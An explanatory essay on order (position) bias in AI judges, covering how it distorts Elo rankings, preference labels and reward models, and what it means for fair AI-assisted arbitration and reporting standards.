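Order effects do the most damage when the order favors the same side every time. A model that is always shown first can rank higher without being any better, and a party that is always presented first can win cases it would otherwise lose. Randomizing the order prevents this by turning the bias into noise. That noise matters little in a ranking built on thousands of comparisons, but it matters a great deal to someone with a single court case. In training, it weakens the signal a model learns from, though researchers have measured this effect only indirectly.

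### A 102-point gap between equal models

Many rankings use Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A model that wins a share *p* of its comparisons with another leads it by 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.

Suppose two models write equally good answers, and the judge picks the first answer 64.3% of the time, the average in Mazur's benchmark. If one model's answers always come first, that model wins 64.3% of the comparisons and gets a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.643/0.357), or about 102 Elo points. More comparisons would narrow the margin of error around 102 but wouldn't remove the lead.

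With random order, the expected lead is zero, but the result still varies by chance. After 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 22 points either way. Random order also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose one model would win 70% of comparisons on quality alone, a lead of 147 points. If position decides 40% of the pairs regardless of quality, the better model wins half of those pairs and 70% of the rest, or 62% in total, which reduces its lead to 85 points.

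Using a second call to judge a new pair is sometimes better than repeating the first pair in reverse order. If two models are equal and the judge's verdict flips with order on 40% of pairs, a pair judged in both orders scores 1, 0 or ½, with a variance of 0.15. Judging two different pairs once each, in random order, gives an average with a variance of 0.125. New pairs therefore produce a slightly less noisy ranking whenever the flip rate is below 50%, but you can't tell from them which verdicts depend on order.

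Order can also distort rankings that don't use a judge model, such as those based on multiple-choice scores. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally show stronger position bias than larger ones. It warns that a small model's multiple-choice score may therefore not reflect its ability.

### When the judge changes

A ranking can also change because its operators replaced the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and varied the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. Of 18 comparisons between one judge and the next in its series, only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Of all the judges they tested, a different one performed best on each of three collections of answer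 pairs.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the flip rate was 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the four MiniMax models. The newest MiniMax model had the highest rate of the four, though the difference could be due to chance. An operator who switched from the smallest Qwen3 to MiniMax would get both fewer order effects and better judgment, so the new ranking alone wouldn't show how much each contributed to the change.

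Software can add a position bias of its own. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and the program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for A. The program didn't record how often this happened, so they don't treat the large changes in accuracy after debate as evidence that debating helped.

Judgments can differ just as much between versions of the same model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals one at a time. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed between versions. Choosing 30% at random each time would change 70% of them.

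The worst case was Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score even though its written comments were specific to each one. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of its scores, but had no effect on version 3.1. Developers therefore need to repeat their wording tests after every update. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on proposals of known quality before it scores anything that matters.

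### From labels to reward models

When developers use an AI judge to produce training data, they label the answer it picks from a pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". A reward model learns to give chosen answers higher scores, and the developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

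Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 40% of pairs when the answers are swapped, and one answer in every pair is better. If the order is random, position produces wrong labels on about 20% of all pairs. If the newer of two models always comes first and the judge favors the first slot, the errors favor the newer model's answers, and a reward model trained on the labels learns to reward whatever distinguishes those answers, such as their length.

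*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) argued that position bias matters less in training than in rankings, because both answers usually come from the same model. No model then gains an unfair advantage, but the bias still produces wrong labels, and these could be common. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the largest of three AI labelers picked the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%.

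*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measures the damage in the most detail. Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in a human preference dataset, then trained two reward models on it, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap between the scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 32.6% were wrong for the larger. By that measure, the smaller model would lose more than half of its signal if the judge with a 40% flip rate supplied its labels.

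Developers might not notice, because they usually check how often a reward model ranks the chosen answer higher, not by how much. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar resilience in a larger reward model, whose average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half its training labels were random.

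Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels he had reversed, the less the selection improved on a random pick. With half of them reversed, the improvement disappeared, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. More worryingly, even this reward model gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

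Close pairs seem to matter most in training a reward model. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Order effects are also concentrated in close pairs, but Wu's result probably overstates their harm. Reversing every label in the group teaches the reward model the opposite preference, whereas random order reverses only about half of the affected labels.

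None of these experiments used labels from a judge whose verdicts depended on order. To test the effect directly, researchers could train one model on labels from a single order and another on labels from both orders, then compare the models' answers.

Reward models can have a position bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through a list of options and found that all five reward models they tested favored some positions, with deviations of 2% to 28%. They didn't examine whether language models trained with these reward models learn the same bias.

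Developers can discard labels that change with the order of the answers, or average the labels from both orders. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do both in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. For DPO, they keep only pairs where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. For reinforcement learning, an answer earns 1 point if it beats a reference answer in both orders, half a point if it wins in one, and nothing if it loses in both.

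The same filter discarded about a fifth of the pairs in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), keeping 307 of 382. The discarded pairs probably included many of the close ones, so a reward model trained on the rest would learn less about fine distinctions.

### What a fair procedure requires

A developer can tolerate some wrong labels, but a party to a dispute usually gets one decision. Suttle and Lillis connect their experiment to the principle that both sides have a right to be heard. A judge must be open to persuasion by either side, but one who always agrees with the most recent argument is a bad judge. Suttle and Lillis also quote an account of administrative law in which a fair hearing includes a decision based only on material the parties could see and answer.

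A party can respond to a document or an argument, but not to where its submission appears in a prompt. On this account, legally irrelevant order, such as the order in which software loads two written submissions, shouldn't decide a case.

Neither party should control the order in which the judge reads the submissions. If an AI judge favored whatever it read last and the software loaded submissions as they arrived, a party could gain an advantage by filing just before the deadline. The parties shouldn't control the wording of the question either, since a landlord would prefer "Should the landlord keep the deposit?" A neutral body could fix the question in advance, draw the order at random after both sides have filed, and record the draw so that nobody can repeat it until they like the result. This gives the parties equal chances, but someone who loses only because of the draw still has a legitimate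 complaint.

### When the two orders disagree

Running both orders reveals cases where the verdict depends on the order, but it doesn't resolve them. In research, a split verdict can count as half a win for each side, because only the totals matter. A court usually has to decide whether a contract is valid or not, so it needs another rule for split verdicts.

An AI adjudication system could refer a case to a person when its two runs disagree. In Suttle and Lillis's split appeals, it would have referred between 11% and 58% of cases, depending on the AI judge. An ordinary caseload would probably produce fewer referrals, because it contains more easy cases. But two runs are a weak check. When a judge decides cases by chance, its two runs will agree on half of them, and those cases would never reach a person.

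Alternatively, the party with the burden of proof could lose. Courts already use this rule when the evidence on a disputed fact is evenly balanced. But a split verdict may mean only that the judge is unreliable, and the rule would make one side lose because of that. With 1,000 claims and a flip rate of 18%, all 180 split cases would go against the claimants, who might have won half of them before a better judge. The rule would also give defendants a reason to make their cases confusing. The burden of proof applies to questions of fact, so it can't settle what a statute means.

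The court could also run the case many more times. Suppose one party wins 70% of runs when its argument comes first and 50% when it comes second. With 50 runs in each order, it would win a majority of the 100 runs about 98% of the time. The result would be reproducible, but winning 60% of an AI judge's runs isn't a legal reason to rule for a party. If the judge always sides with whichever party argues first, the count stays tied however many runs there are.

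Extra runs are more useful for deciding which cases to refer. If a judge decides a case by chance, all six runs will agree about 3% of the time with three runs in each order, compared with 50% for both runs with one in each order. Referring every case without a unanimous result would therefore catch nearly all such cases, but would require three times as many runs.

### An AI arbitrator

The best-known system of this kind comes from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organization that administers disputes outside the courts. It initially handles two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and refined it with examples labeled by experts, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) describes how the system reviews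 the submissions, identifies the issues, summarizes the case and drafts an award.

The parties can confirm that the AI arbitrator has summarized their claims correctly, and a human arbitrator then validates the whole analysis (American Arbitration Association, *AI Arbitrator*, 2025). The human arbitrator can edit the draft and signs the final award (LawNext, *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes*, 2025). As of March 2026, the system had not issued an award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

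The AAA says starting with a narrow set of cases let it test accuracy, oversight and transparency. It doesn't appear to have published any test of whether a draft award changes when the two submissions swap places or when the question is worded differently.

Neither human check would reliably catch an order effect. Even if both parties approve their summaries, the order of those summaries could still influence the draft. The arbitrator sees one draft with reasons for one outcome, and those reasons may be accurate but incomplete, like GPT-4's explanations of its choice between two lists of etiquette tips.

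People can also be willing to defend a choice that isn't theirs. In another part of his study, Wu asked 50 people to choose between two AI answers, then showed them the rejected one as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials. The rate should be much lower for an arbitrator, who has expertise, more time and a professional duty to check, but it would be safer to generate a draft in each order and give the arbitrator both whenever the two conflict.

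### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records, achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and let a person override the output. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

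The Act doesn't prescribe a swap test or set a maximum flip rate. Still, a provider would find it hard to call a system robust if its draft rulings depended on which submission it read first.

### The comparison with human judges

People show order effects too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that human annotators preferred the later of two answers more often, by 5.1 percentage points. The paper calls this small next to the 25% to 75% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 and Claude. But GPT-4 and Claude were judging near-identical answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

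A fair comparison would give people and AI judges the same cases and instructions, with the order of the parties randomized. The experimenter could show each order to a separate group of people and measure how much a party's chance of winning changes when it is presented first instead of second. The same measure works for an AI judge over repeated runs. Flip rates would be a poor measure, because a person who sees the same case twice may remember the first verdict, and two people may disagree for reasons unrelated to order. For court use, the people should be judges or arbitrators, not crowd workers or the participants who judged the detective-story debates.

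Even if human and AI judges had order effects of the same size, the consequences would differ. Human judges differ in their habits, so some of their biases cancel out across a court system, while a single AI judge would apply the same bias to every case. But anyone with access to the AI judge can test it on thousands of cases with the order swapped before it decides a real one, which no court could do with a human judge.

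### What to report

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit is irrelevant and change it when a small edit matters. Yang and colleagues add that a report should explain how the software handled ties and unreadable replies. A short report on an AI judge, with invented figures, could look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
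| Judge and prompt | Exact model version, settings and full prompt |
| Both orders | 420 pairs; of the 400 without ties, 60 were "first both times" and 28 "second both times" (flip rate 22%, first-pick rate 54%) |
| Repeat noise | On the same 400 pairs, 6% of verdicts changed when the order stayed the same |
| Ties and failures | 20 pairs tied in both orders; 3 unreadable replies, all rerun |
| Wordings tried | Four equivalent wordings, all published; 9% of verdicts depended on the wording |
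| Relevant changes | Reversing a decisive fact changed the verdict in 46 of 50 cases |

The list of wordings should include any that the experimenters tried and dropped, because otherwise they could publish only the one that made the judge look most consistent. A court or arbitration service should also state how it decided cases where the two orders produced different results.
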